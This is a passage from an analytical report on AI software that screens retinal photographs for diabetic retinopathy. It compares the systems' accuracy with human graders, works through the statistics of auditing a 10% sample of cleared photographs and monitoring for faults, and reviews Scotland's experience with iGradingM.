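| Remidio | 87.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 82.2 |
| MONA | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 90.2 | 76.2 |
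| Retmarker | 87.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 89.8 | 81.9 |

DRISTi and Retmarker each missed about seven percentage points more referable disease in Black people than in White people. They also raised fewer false alarms in Black people. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54.4% of White people and 37.8% of Black people. One would expect both differences if the software generally gave Black people's photographs lower scores, so that fewer of them reached the same threshold. A service could perhaps correct for lower scores, but it would first have to check for them.

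Among people without referable disease, EyeArt showed the opposite pattern, flagging 48.1% of Black people and 35.8% of White people. Its sensitivity hardly differed between the groups, so it would be no more likely to miss disease in Black patients, but it would save less human work in a service with many Black patients.

Age made a bigger difference than ethnicity. Most systems missed more referable disease and raised more false alarms among people aged 75 and over. In this group, MONA missed almost a quarter of referable disease. EyeArt missed little but flagged 56% of those without referable disease, compared with 33% of those without it aged 45 to 59. Cataracts and small pupils are the likely cause, since both make photographs poorer. They also make grading harder for people, whose sensitivity fell with age too but stayed between 92.1% and 95.7%. DRISTi is the exception in the table,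 with its lowest sensitivity in people under 30.

Based on these results, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers identified EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC as the systems at least as sensitive as primary graders in every ethnic and age group. No other study in their review compared software with graders by ethnicity or age, so this finding comes from one London programme.

### Are the systems as good as human graders?

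Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems detected R2 and R3 at least as well as primary graders. This is correct on their main measure, where primary graders detected 95.4% of R2 and 95.8% of R3, and no system did worse on either.

But the measure is stricter for people than for software. It counts a case as caught if the software flags anything, even a single microaneurysm or a photograph it cannot read, whereas a grader must give a referable grade. If a grader mistakes R2 for R1, the measure counts a miss, but in practice the photographs still go to a secondary grader who can correct the mistake, just as they would if the software had flagged them.

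The paper's figures also allow a fairer comparison, between the visits each system cleared and those in which primary graders recorded no retinopathy. The graders saw at least some retinopathy in 99.4% of the R2 visits and 98.4% of the R3 visits. Of the 5,859 R2 and R3 visits, they graded about 260 too low for referral, but they recorded no retinopathy in only about 55. EyeArt and NEC cleared about 20 visits each, EyeCheckup AI cleared about 65, and the other five systems cleared between 100 and 170. On this measure, two systems did better than the graders, one did about as well, and five did worse.

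The same problem affects the figure for all referable disease. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers give primary graders a sensitivity of 94.6% and judged three systems similar or better. That figure leaves out people with R1M1 whom the primary grader marked as R1M0, although their photographs would also go to a second reader. A fair figure must be higher, and EyeCheckup AI, at 95.8%, could easily fall below it.

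The reference standard favours the graders, because the primary grade is also the final one for nine tenths of the sets that primary graders call normal. If a primary grader overlooks new vessels in one of these sets, the study records the patient as healthy. It then counts a false alarm against software that flags the vessels and a correct result for software that clears the photographs. The reviewers therefore think the study probably overstates the graders' accuracy and understates the software's.

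A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If all 55 cases of R2 and R3 in which the primary grader saw no retinopathy were found in the random tenth that secondary graders check, about 500 more would have been missed in the nine tenths that nobody checked. The graders' true detection rate for these grades would then be about 91%, rather than the 99% the study implies. This is almost certainly too pessimistic, because some of the 55 probably reached a senior grader for other reasons, such as poor photographs. Heydon and colleagues also point to earlier work by the same group, in which the accuracy figures hardly changed after an expert reading centre reviewed the human grades.

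The study cannot show how much better any system is than the graders, because the two distortions have opposite effects and nobody has measured the second. It does give good reason to think that EyeArt and NEC are at least as good as the graders at noticing severe disease. Whether this is also true of the other six systems depends on how one counts. No study of this design can detect disease that both the grader and the software missed, because it isn't in the records.

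### Results from other places

Software did worse in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, in which Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 photographs from two American veterans' hospitals. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, according to a later summary by team members Lu, Rajesh and colleagues in *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*.

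Experts then reread a smaller set of 7,379 photographs, which allowed the systems to be compared with the hospitals' own graders. The graders had detected 82.2% of retinopathy. Two systems detected clearly more, at 92.7%, and two clearly less. Only one system matched the graders on both sensitivity and specificity. The most alarming result was that one system found 74.4% of proliferative disease cases, when the graders had found them all.

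The photographs differed from English ones, and one of the two hospitals did not routinely widen patients' pupils, so these figures are a poor guide to how the software would perform in England. They do show that a product on sale can miss a quarter of the most dangerous disease. Lee and colleagues did not say which results came from which system, so although the makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker took part, a health service cannot tell how their products performed. Rudnicka's team named every product, which may be their study's most useful feature for a buyer.

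Some results from abroad look better than London's. In a 2025 Czech study, a system called Aireen had higher sensitivity (92.1% for any retinopathy) and specificity (90.7%) than retina specialists. But the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias. When the software and the doctors agreed, the researchers assumed they were right, and one author had received fees from a company that makes such software.

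New studies often include too few serious cases to show much about safety. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reports on 1,051 patients whose photographs went through a system called DAIRET in 2025. The system missed none of the 25 cases of referable disease, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. None of the patients had severe disease. DAIRET also cleared 75 of the 160 people with mild retinopathy, so it could not do the job proposed for England.

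### What a diabetic retinopathy score leaves out

Human graders see the result of the patient's vision test, but the software in these studies was given only photographs. In the English programme, staff have to check the front of the eye and the macula if the result is 6/12 or worse and a lazy eye or macular degeneration does not explain it. A result of 6/12 means that the person can read at six metres only what someone with normal sight can read at twelve. Software given only photographs would clear a person with poor sight and a normal-looking retina without this check.

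Rudnicka and colleagues tried to reduce the misses by counting everyone with vision of 6/12 or worse as positive, whatever the software's result. The lowest sensitivity for referable disease among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%, and the lowest for R1M1 rose from 79.5% to 83.6%. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because one of the English rules for maculopathy requires poor vision, so everyone who has M1 under that rule also meets the new test. Rudnicka and colleagues describe the extra work as slight, which may be true for most systems, but the lowest share of visits needing a human reader rose from 23% to 35%. The rule could add little to the sensitivity of EyeArt and NEC, but it would still protect people whose sight is failing for some other reason.

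These tests give the least information about other eye diseases. If a photograph showed no diabetic damage but clear signs of macular degeneration, the visit would count as R0M0 in the London study. A system that cleared it would be marked correct, and one that flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues report that the software missed fewer than 0.5% of cases that the programme later referred for diabetic retinopathy or other conditions, but this figure covers only people who also had referable retinopathy. People with no diabetic damage are the most likely to have another disease missed. To find out how many other diseases would go unnoticed, researchers would have to record what else graders find in that group and compare it with what the software flags.

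## What a ten per cent sample can and cannot detect

In the London test, researchers could count the software's misses because people had already graded the photographs. In a working service, nobody would look at nine tenths of the photographs the software cleared, so almost all the early evidence of missed cases would come from the audit sample. That sample can give a fair estimate of how much referable disease the software misses overall. It is much weaker for proliferative retinopathy (R3), the disease most likely to blind someone soon, because at a large centre it would contain about one missed case of R3 every two years.

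### A year of screening and its sample

Suppose 100,000 people have readable photographs in a year, slightly more than in North East London. At the rate Rudnicka and colleagues found there, 12,500 of them have referable retinopathy. The table uses the accuracy of three systems in that test and assumes that people read exactly a tenth of the AI-negatives and make no mistakes.

| | NEC | EyeArt | MONA |
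|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the software clears | 26,850 | 52,900 | 77,700 |
| Missed cases among them | 163 | 225 | 1,975 |
| Sets in the audit sample | 2,685 | 5,290 | 7,770 |
| Missed cases in the sample | 16 | 22 | 198 |
| Sampled sets per missed case | 165 | 235 | 39 |

With EyeArt, graders would read 5,290 sets to find about 22 people with referable disease, about 21 of whom would have its mildest form, R1M1.

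The last row is easy to misuse. Missed cases make up a larger share of NEC's sample than of EyeArt's, although NEC misses fewer people, because NEC clears only half as many sets and so its sample includes fewer healthy people. The same confusion has occurred in cervical screening, where laboratories check smears for abnormal cells. In a 1997 appendix on false negatives, the CDC, the American public health agency, noted that published false-negative rates ranged from under 1% to 93%. Some studies had reported the share of negative smears that proved abnormal on review, instead of the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory missed, which is the correct measure.

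### Estimating sensitivity from the sample

To get a sensitivity, a service has to scale up the misses it finds and compare them with the disease the software caught:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + m/f)

Sensitivity can be estimated as TP / (TP + m/f), where TP is the number of people whom the software flagged and graders confirmed as having referable disease, m is the number of missed cases found in the sample, and f is the share of the software's negative results that graders check. For EyeArt, TP would be about 12,280. If graders found 22 missed cases in a tenth of the negative results, the estimated total would be 220, and the sensitivity would be 12,280 / 12,500, or 98.2%.

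Chance affects how many missed cases fall into the sample. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

sensitivity × √(m(1 − f)) / (f × N)

where N is the estimated number of people with the disease, TP + m/f. For EyeArt this comes to 0.35 percentage points, and a 95% margin is about twice that. In 19 years out of 20, the sample would contain between 14 and 31 missed cases, giving estimates between 98.9% and 97.5%. The margin is 0.6 points for NEC and 1.8 for MONA. One year's sample would therefore easily distinguish MONA from the other two but could not show whether NEC or EyeArt was more sensitive.

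These margins depend on London's high rate of disease and would be wider in a service with less. If only 3% of people had referable retinopathy, as in the earlier example of 10,000 people, EyeArt would miss 54 cases in 100,000. The sample would grow to about 5,800 sets, because EyeArt would clear more healthy people, but it would contain only five missed cases. The margin would double to 1.4 points.

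If graders find no missed cases in a sample of n sets, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding none. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". For 5,290 sets, the limit is one in 1,763, or 30 missed cases among the 52,900 that EyeArt clears. An exact calculation gives 28, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 28 times is about 5%. Whenever people read a tenth of the cleared sets and find no missed cases, there may still be up to 28, whether the sets come from a small clinic or the whole country.

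In a national scheme in Thailand, a ten per cent sample was large enough to estimate the overall miss rate but too small to judge individual laboratories. In *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, the Thai Society of Cytology reports on 124 laboratories that re-read a random tenth of their negative cervical smears from 2010 to 2014. From the 330,075 smears re-read, it estimated that the laboratories missed 13.8% of the more serious abnormalities. But each laboratory re-read only about 530 smears a year on average, and at the scheme's overall rate of 0.63%, about three of these would have been abnormal.

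### How long a fall in sensitivity for R3 would take to show

In the London test, EyeArt detected 99.4% of R3 cases and missed about 12 in two years. A random tenth of the AI-negatives would contain 1.2 of those missed cases on average, with a 28% chance of containing none.

Suppose that sensitivity for R3 fell to 97%, which is close to MONA's level in the London test, perhaps after a software update or a change of camera. A centre the size of North East London would then miss about 30 cases a year instead of six, and its sample would contain about three of these a year instead of 0.6.

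A screening service has to decide how many missed cases should set off an investigation. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that current monitoring tends to be manual, sporadic and reactive. They argue that services should treat the decision to investigate as a formal statistical test, choosing in advance the smallest loss of accuracy that matters and how often they can accept a false alarm or an overlooked fault.

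The table applies simple rules of this kind. For England, it uses the 8,782 urgent referrals in 2017–18 as the yearly number of people with active R3. "Found" means the missed cases of R3 that fall in the audit sample.

| | One London-sized centre | All of England | One centre, but England counts as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rule | 3 or more found in a year | 5 or more found in a quarter | 5 or more found in a quarter |
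| Usual number found | 0.6 a year | 1.3 a quarter | 1.3 a quarter |
| Number found after the fall | 3.0 a year | 6.6 a quarter | 1.9 a quarter |
| False alarms | Once in 45 years | Once in 22 years | Once in 22 years |
| Average time to alarm | 21 months | 4 months | 5½ years |
| R3 missed by then | 52 | 84 | 165 |

The single centre would have a 57% chance of noticing within a year and a 92% chance within three years. If it noticed after 21 months, it would have cleared about 52 people with R3, and graders would have seen the photographs of only about five of them.

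Pooling samples nationally shortens the delay to about four months, as long as the fault affects every centre. If R3 were as common everywhere as in the London collection, there would be some 21,600 cases a year and the delay would be only a month or two. But more people would be missed before the alarm than at the single centre, because a national fault harms people everywhere. Pooling would also hide a fault at one centre almost completely. A service would need to count missed cases both nationally and centre by centre, and accept that the local count will be slow to reveal a fault.

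These delays also assume that someone knows the usual miss rate. Given the number of cases in the London test, EyeArt's true sensitivity for R3 could be between 98.9% and 99.7%. If it is 98.9%, the single centre's rule would produce a false alarm about once in ten years.

Counting misses by calendar year can split a cluster that straddles New Year. A cumulative sum chart avoids this. Each missed case in the sample adds one point to a running score, which falls by 1.5 points a year but never below zero, and a score of two triggers an alarm. Three missed cases within eight months would trigger it. For the London-sized centre, the average delay would drop from 21 months to about 15, with a false alarm roughly once in 30 years. This is a useful gain for no extra reading, but 15 months is still a long time for someone with proliferative disease.

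Better statistics could not remove most of that delay. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) divides the time it takes to detect a rise in errors into the wait for the next checked case and the time needed to gather enough evidence. If a service checks every tenth case, at most nine pass before the next check, and the London centre would get through that many AI-negatives within an hour or so. Nearly all the delay comes from gathering evidence, because missed R3 is rare. Even if people read every AI-negative at the centre, an alarm set at five missed cases in a quarter would still take about three months.

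### Background retinopathy as an earlier warning

The software is also supposed to flag background retinopathy (R1), but it misses far more of it. EyeArt cleared 15.5% of the London visits with R1M0. In the example of 100,000 people, that is about 3,140 sets. The sample would include 314 of them, 14 times as many as the missed cases of referable disease.

If EyeArt began to clear 20% of R1M0 cases instead of 15.5%, the number of these cases in one centre's sample would rise from about 78 a quarter to about 101, and the centre would probably notice within three to six months. Most eyes with R2 or R3 also have the small haemorrhages and microaneurysms that define R1, so software that has become worse at detecting these might soon miss more serious disease too.

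Results for R1 are an imperfect warning of a change in the software. Human graders miss about 11% of R1, according to earlier work cited by Rudnicka and colleagues, so a change in the graders could look like a change in the software. The software could also become unable to recognise one sign of advanced disease, such as new vessels without much other damage, while its results for R1 stayed the same. But a service that counted only missed referable disease would ignore most of the information in its sample.

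### When the checkers make mistakes

The figures so far assume that the people who read the sample make no mistakes. If they recognised only 80% of the referable disease the software had missed, they would find 18 of the cases EyeArt missed, not 22, and its estimated sensitivity would be 98.6% when the truth was 98.2%. For MONA, the estimate would be 87% when the truth was 84%. Both estimates are too high, and the error is larger for the less sensitive software.

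In earlier studies, human graders missed only 2–4% of referable cases, but these were ordinary cases. Cases that software misses are probably harder for people too, since both can miss disease when the damage is faint or the picture is cloudy. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) raised this objection to re-read samples in cervical screening in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, arguing that laboratories should not calculate a false-negative rate from routine re-reading because the second readers miss many cases themselves and nobody can measure how many.

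Checkers who see disease that isn't there can distort the estimate even more. If they wrongly called one in 200 healthy sets referable, they would add 26 false "misses" to EyeArt's 22 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 96.2%. Even such a low error rate has a large effect because healthy people far outnumber missed cases in the sample. An arbitration grader therefore needs to confirm each apparent miss before anyone counts it, as the proposed pathway already allows.

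Arbitration cannot correct for disease that the graders overlook, because they don't refer those photographs to it. A service could measure how often this happens by adding photographs of confirmed disease to the sample, under dummy patient records, and counting how many the graders catch. If they caught 80 out of 100, the service would divide the number of AI misses they found in the sample by 0.8. With 18 found in a tenth of the AI-negatives, the corrected total would be 18 / (0.1 × 0.8), or 225.

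The planted cases would have to be as hard as the ones the software misses. A set full of obvious haemorrhages would overstate the graders' detection rate. The roughly 440 London visits with referable disease that EyeArt cleared would be a natural source. Even with 100 planted cases, chance would leave the detection rate uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Planting would also make disease about five times as common in the sample, which could make graders more alert than usual.

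### The people outside the sample

In the EyeArt example, about 22 people with referable disease would get a correct result because their photographs happened to be in the sample. The other 203 would get a letter telling them to come back in a year or two. The sample helps them only if it leads someone to find and correct a fault.

Discovering the problem could still help some of these people, because the service keeps their photographs. It could recheck the AI-negatives from the affected period using corrected software, another company's system or human graders. After 21 months the London-sized centre would have about 90,000 of these sets of photographs, too many for people to read quickly. A clear pattern in the missed cases would narrow the search. For example, if all those in the sample came from one camera, graders could begin with that camera's photographs.

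A later visit may catch disease that the software missed, depending on how often the software repeats its mistakes. If its mistakes at each visit were independent, EyeArt would miss 1.8% of the 225 people again at the next visit, or about four. If it always repeated its mistakes, it would miss all 225. The true number must be somewhere between. The software may catch the disease the second time because new photographs differ in focus and lighting, or because the disease has got worse and is easier to see. But a small pupil, a cataract or an unusual kind of damage can still be there a year later and cause another miss. The London collection could help show how often misses are repeated, since many of the people in it came more than once, but Rudnicka and colleagues report accuracy for each visit separately.

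A purely random sample gives little protection against repeated misses. After five AI-negative visits in a row, a patient would have a 41% chance of having had any photographs read by a person. Taking patients in rotation would guarantee everyone a human reading for the same amount of work, but only at every tenth visit, which is once every 20 years for someone screened every two years. A safeguard that takes less work would be to have a person read the photographs before any patient moves from yearly to two-yearly screening, because a mistake at that point would last longest.

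### Reading more, or choosing what to read

The simplest remedy is the larger sample that the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers suggest. In the EyeArt example, checking 20% of cleared sets instead of 10% would double the number of missed cases found to 45 and cut the standard error of the estimated total from 45 to 30. At 50% the standard error would be 15, but graders would have to read more than 26,000 cleared sets a year.

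Checking a large share of the AI-negatives makes most sense at the start, when nobody knows how the software performs with the local cameras and patients. If people read all of them for the first few months, the service would have a baseline for judging later changes and could then reduce the share. It could raise the share again after a software update or if a control chart showed misses rising. Reading every AI-negative gathers evidence ten times as fast as reading a tenth, so even a few weeks of full reading could show whether a suspicious run of misses was due to chance.

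Graders could read the sets most likely to be wrong instead of reading more sets. Missed cases probably score just below the software's threshold more often than far below it. Suppose the highest-scoring fifth of EyeArt's AI-negatives contained 80% of its missed cases. The table compares three ways of allocating the same 5,290 readings. To estimate the total number of missed cases, the service would divide the number found in each group by the share of that group it had read, then add the results.

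| Share read of the top fifth | Share read of the rest | Missed cases found | Standard error of the estimated total of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 48 | 35 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 73 | 45 |

Drawing moderately more of the sample from high scores finds twice as many missed cases as simple random sampling and gives a better estimate. Concentrating further on high scores finds over three times as many, but the estimate is no more precise than with simple random sampling. One missed case among the low scores would count as 40, so the estimate would vary widely depending on whether graders happened to find one. A service has to decide how to balance helping patients now against learning about the software.

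Experiments in other fields give similar results. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates checking a program that looks for a rare kind of text. Taking 60 items from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the estimated sensitivity from 0.034 to 0.014. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a method that divides cases into groups and then favours likely errors within each group. With 100 readings from a collection of handwritten digits, the method's average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gain was much smaller on breast cancer data, where random sampling's average squared error was 1.65 times the method's. On the same data, favouring likely errors without first grouping the cases did slightly worse than random sampling, because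 the scores were a poor guide to the errors.

Inaccurate scores are the main danger in eye screening too. If software cannot detect a certain sign, as seems to have been the case with IDx-DR in the Dutch study, it may give eyes with that sign very low scores, and a sample that favours high scores would then contain few of them. A service should therefore include in its sample a random share of the low-scoring eyes, large enough to reveal a whole class of misses.

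In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of checking by sending a person every decision below a confidence threshold and a random share of the rest. When a check reveals an error, the threshold moves, so that the share of errors escaping human review settles at a level chosen in advance. With a plain 10% sample, 90% of errors escape review. They tested the method on tasks such as screening harmful requests to chatbots and labelling data.

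The method's guarantee needs no assumptions about how errors arise, but it weakens when errors are rare. The share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, γ is the random share and n is the total number of errors. With a random share of 10% and EyeArt's 225 missed cases, the 1/γ term alone allows a difference of 4.4 percentage points. With six missed cases of R3 in a year, it allows more than 100 points, so the guarantee places no limit on the share that escapes. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose another measure for rare errors.

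Services could also choose which photographs to check by patient group. The 1998 study *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* made the case for this in cervical screening by sorting smears from 11 clinical sources by how often each source produced abnormal results. In eye screening, a service could check more of the AI-cleared photographs from people over 75, because most systems missed more disease in that group.

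The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers want an in-service evaluation to report accuracy by centre, age, sex and ethnicity, which also requires a larger sample. In the EyeArt example, if a group had a tenth of the referable disease, the sample would contain about two of its missed cases a year. If sensitivity in that group were seven percentage points lower, as it was for DRISTi in Black people compared with White people, the number would rise to 11 and someone would probably notice. If the software missed disease at twice the rate in that group as elsewhere, the number would rise only to four or five, which could easily be chance.

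### Watching the photographs and the software's results

A change in the share of people the software clears can show up long before missed cases do. The North East London programme sees about 1,900 people with readable photographs in a week, and EyeArt would clear about 53% of them. If it suddenly cleared 56%, one week's results would usually be enough to reveal the change, without anyone reading the photographs. But the cause may be a change in the patients rather than the software. Two-yearly screening, for example, lowers the share that the software can clear.

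England already monitors its human graders in this way. PHE Screening's guidance on differences in grading outcomes describes quarterly plots that compare local services on four measures, including the share of non-referable results graded R1 and the share of people with ungradable photographs. The method allows for ordinary differences between populations. A service must investigate if it is still more than three standard deviations from the average, or if it has a very unusual combination of results. In one worked example, a service with too few R1 grades has to recheck its 10% sample for missed early disease.

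The same plots compare services with one another, so they could reveal a camera fault that disrupted the software at one centre, but not a faulty update that reached every centre on the same day and shifted all their results together. To detect such an update, the programme would need to compare each service's results with its own earlier ones.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, also tried to detect changes in the photographs directly, using 130,486 retinal images. Their best method trains a second program to tell older photographs from recent ones. If the program does better than chance on photographs it has not seen, the two sets must differ. About 1,000 images were enough to detect a change in picture quality every time, and the London programme takes that many in a day. Detecting very poor pictures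 of a kind absent from the older set took only 150. But the method needed more than 30,000 images to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, whose retinas look the same to people.

However, a change in the photographs may do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two programs that look for disease on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways. A monitor of the programs' internal processing raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, and a monitor of their outputs for 52%. The team then changed the internal processing without changing any output, and the first monitor raised an alarm every time, even though the programs' answers were no worse. Both programs had performed below the team's own minimum standard on the unaltered X-rays, so the percentages may not apply to better products. The finding that a monitor can raise an alarm over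 a harmless change would still hold, because it follows from the way the team built the test.

Cao found the same ambiguity in American income data. The inputs to a prediction program trained on people in California changed by similarly large amounts in Washington DC and South Dakota, but its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's solution is to increase human checking when the inputs change, and to raise an alarm only on the results of that checking. This can remove the wait for the next check when a harmful change alters the inputs, but a harmless change may lead the service to check nearly everything. In a screening programme, a new camera could mean weeks of reading almost every AI-negative. That might be sensible if the service still had enough graders.

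### Fixed test sets and later records

When the software changes, a service can test the new version on old photographs with known grades instead of waiting for new patients. Running it on all 1,978 London visits with R3 would take about five and a half hours at ten seconds each. If sensitivity had fallen from 99.4% to 97%, the new version would miss about 59 of them where the old one had missed 12, and the service would know before any patient received a wrong result from it. The service could also see which eyes the new version had started to miss. Since most products are updated regularly, this is probably the best value of the remedies.

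The test set has to stay secret, because good results would prove little if manufacturers could train their software on it. It also needs new cases from time to time, because old photographs cannot show how well the software works with a new camera or a changing population. The set contains only disease that people found, so it cannot reveal a kind of damage that both graders and software miss.

Later records can reveal some of that damage. If someone's photographs show R3 at one visit, graders can recheck the AI-negative photographs from the previous visit. Hospital records can identify people who developed symptoms between visits. Unlike the audit sample, these searches cover everyone the software cleared. They are slow, though, and looking back from later screens works only if the software flags the disease the next time. Someone it missed twice would appear healthy in the records unless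 they went to hospital or were included in a later sample.

Repeated misses can also bias statistical estimates of accuracy. *The use of statistical methodology to determine the accuracy of grading (2016)* used successive screening results to estimate how retinopathy progressed and how often graders recorded the wrong grade. Its method, a hidden Markov model, treats the true state of the eye as unknown and finds the combination of progression and grading error that best explains the sequence of grades. Such models normally assume that an error at one visit does not make an error at the next more likely. That may be reasonable when different people grade each visit, but if software kept making the same mistake, the model would tend to treat a diseased eye as healthy and overestimate the software's accuracy.

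Waiting for doctors to report missed cases would be weaker still. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), which discusses a similar plan for X-rays in the UK, warns that this is likely to be insufficient because people report so few problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software calls normal. In eye screening, the nearest thing to a real test of this idea is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which examines Google's software after its use on about 600,000 patients.

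## Scotland and Portugal: screening programmes where software already clears photographs

Scotland's national programme has used software as its first grader since 2011, and central Portugal's regional programme introduced software in the same year. These two programmes have the longest experience of an arrangement like the one proposed for England. But most of the published evidence comes from tests on stored photographs, and very little of it is about people whom the software has cleared in routine screening.

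### How the Scottish software works

The Scottish software, iGradingM, first checks the photograph's quality. It finds the optic disc and the centre of the macula to confirm that the camera was aimed correctly, then checks that enough small blood vessels are visible. If either eye lacks an adequate photograph, a person has to look at the set.

The program then searches for one kind of damage, small dark dots that may be microaneurysms or tiny haemorrhages. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) describes how a filter separates dark dots from the lines of the blood vessels. A classifier then uses each dot's area, contrast and likelihood of lying on a vessel to decide whether it is real damage. Dirt inside a camera can look like a microaneurysm, so the program ignores dots that keep appearing in the same place in one camera's photographs. If the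 program accepts even one dot as damage, it sends the set of photographs to a person.

Descriptions of iGradingM as rule-based and as machine learning are both partly right. Programmers chose the sign to look for, the measurements to use and the rule that one dot is enough, but the classifier learned to recognise real dots from 35 photographs in which people had marked 198 of them. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, call the software "support vector machine-based", after a standard method for learning the boundary between two groups of labelled examples. The version Fleming's team described in 2010 could learn only about dots, unlike the newer systems.

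### The audit that persuaded Scotland

The Scottish programme asked for an audit before adopting the software. The 2010 paper reports the results for 33,535 patients screened in Glasgow and Fife in 2007 and January 2008. Human graders had already read all the photographs. Seven senior ophthalmologists regraded the photographs of patients whom the software had cleared but the programme had referred, recalled early or sent for a slit lamp examination. The table uses their decisions. Scotland's R and M grades differ from England's, so the table describes the grades in words.

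| Grade | Patients | Cleared by the software | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 21,503 | 10,835 | 49.6% |
| Mild background retinopathy | 7,964 | 1,286 | 83.9% |
| More than mild retinopathy | 697 | 0 | 100% |
| Maculopathy, recall in six months | 387 | 3 | 99.2% |
| Maculopathy, refer to hospital | 1,130 | 31 | 97.3% |
| Ungradable | 1,827 | 3 | 99.8% |
| Ophthalmologists could not agree | 27 | 27 | – |
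| Total | 33,535 | 12,185 | 63.7% |

The software cleared 36.3% of patients, compared with 45.7% in an earlier study in Grampian. Fleming and colleagues suspected that dirty cameras caused the difference, since eight of the ten cameras in the audit produced false dots. The World Health Organization's account of the programme, *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), puts the share cleared in routine use at about 40%.

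The software flagged half of the people with no retinopathy, and it missed none of the 697 with more than mild retinopathy outside the macula. The 31 people it cleared who should have gone to hospital all had maculopathy. Fleming and colleagues suggest that these people's eyes had obvious deposits from leaking vessels but no obvious microaneurysms, the dots the program looks for, so it would miss them every time until dots appeared. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) used 8,271 visits in South London to test a later version that also looks for these deposits and for larger haemorrhages.

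Fleming and colleagues thought that few of the 31 would have come to harm. In another Scottish study, only 13.2% of people with signs of referable maculopathy had laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 would have been treated, and the next screening visit might have caught some of them. Their argument is reasonable, but the laser study appeared in 2008, before eye injections became a common treatment for macular swelling, so more of the 31 might qualify for treatment today.

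The seven ophthalmologists reviewed 127 patients. At least five of them agreed that the software had been wrong to clear 37 patients and right to clear 63. On the other 27, fewer than five agreed either way. All seven gave the same grade in only 20 cases. The number of missed cases found in any such audit therefore depends partly on who does the checking.

The audit could not count disease that both the software and the graders had missed, because nobody looked again at the other 12,058 people whom the software cleared. This is its main weakness, and the London test shares it. Medalytix, the company that marketed the software, paid for the audit, and three of the six authors expected to earn money if health services adopted the product.

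### Who checks the photographs that the software clears

Photographs that iGradingM flags go to a level 1 grader. If that grader confirms disease or cannot read them, they go to a level 2 grader, who passes anything worse than mild disease to a level 3 grader. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review calls iGradingM a primary grader, but it acts as a filter, because the photographs it flags still enter the full human grading pathway. Scotland's experience therefore provides little evidence about using software to replace the primary grader.

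The published safeguards for photographs that iGradingM clears are vague. According to WHO, the programme checks the software's results through continuous internal quality assurance and a twice-yearly test, which the software takes along with every human grader. Graders have about a month to grade up to 100 images and must meet a set standard. A fixed test set like this can detect a faulty software update but not a problem with a new camera in one clinic.

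WHO does not say how many cleared photographs, if any, people read in the internal checks. Senior ophthalmologists regrade 500 random images a year from each level 1 and level 2 grader, but people have already graded these images, so they include none that the software cleared. Even if the programme also checked 500 of the software's negatives a year, it would find only one or two missed cases at the audit's rate of 37 in 12,185.

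*Diabetic eye screening* (Healthcare Improvement Scotland, 2026), which sets the current national standards, requires staff who grade images to take part in external quality assurance and health boards to buy and maintain grading software according to national protocols. It does not require people to check any of the photographs the software clears, although the protocols or the programme's performance indicators could. The standards also tell patients they can be confident their results "have been reviewed and assessed by appropriately trained staff", which is normally untrue for the roughly 40% whose photographs the software clears.

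### Why later graders cannot repair a miss

Fleming's 2024 study tested iGradingM on a harder set of 743 images, which the programme uses to test its graders and had chosen to include many difficult cases. The counts given here come from the UK National Screening Committee's review of the study. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists decided that 583 images showed disease or were ungradable and that 160 showed no disease. The figures for human graders are averages over more than 46,000 gradings.

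| | Missed, of 583 | False alarms, of 160 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 41 | 61 | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| Final programme grade | 42 | 16 | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| One human grader | about 24 | about 40 | 95.8% | 75.3% |

The final grade is the result after iGradingM and up to three levels of human grading. The human graders removed 45 of the software's 61 false alarms, which raised specificity from 61.9% to 90.0%. They could not catch the cases the software missed, because they see only the images it flags. They kept 541 of the 542 diseased or unreadable images that reached them, so sensitivity fell slightly, from 93.0% for the software alone to 92.8% for the whole pathway.

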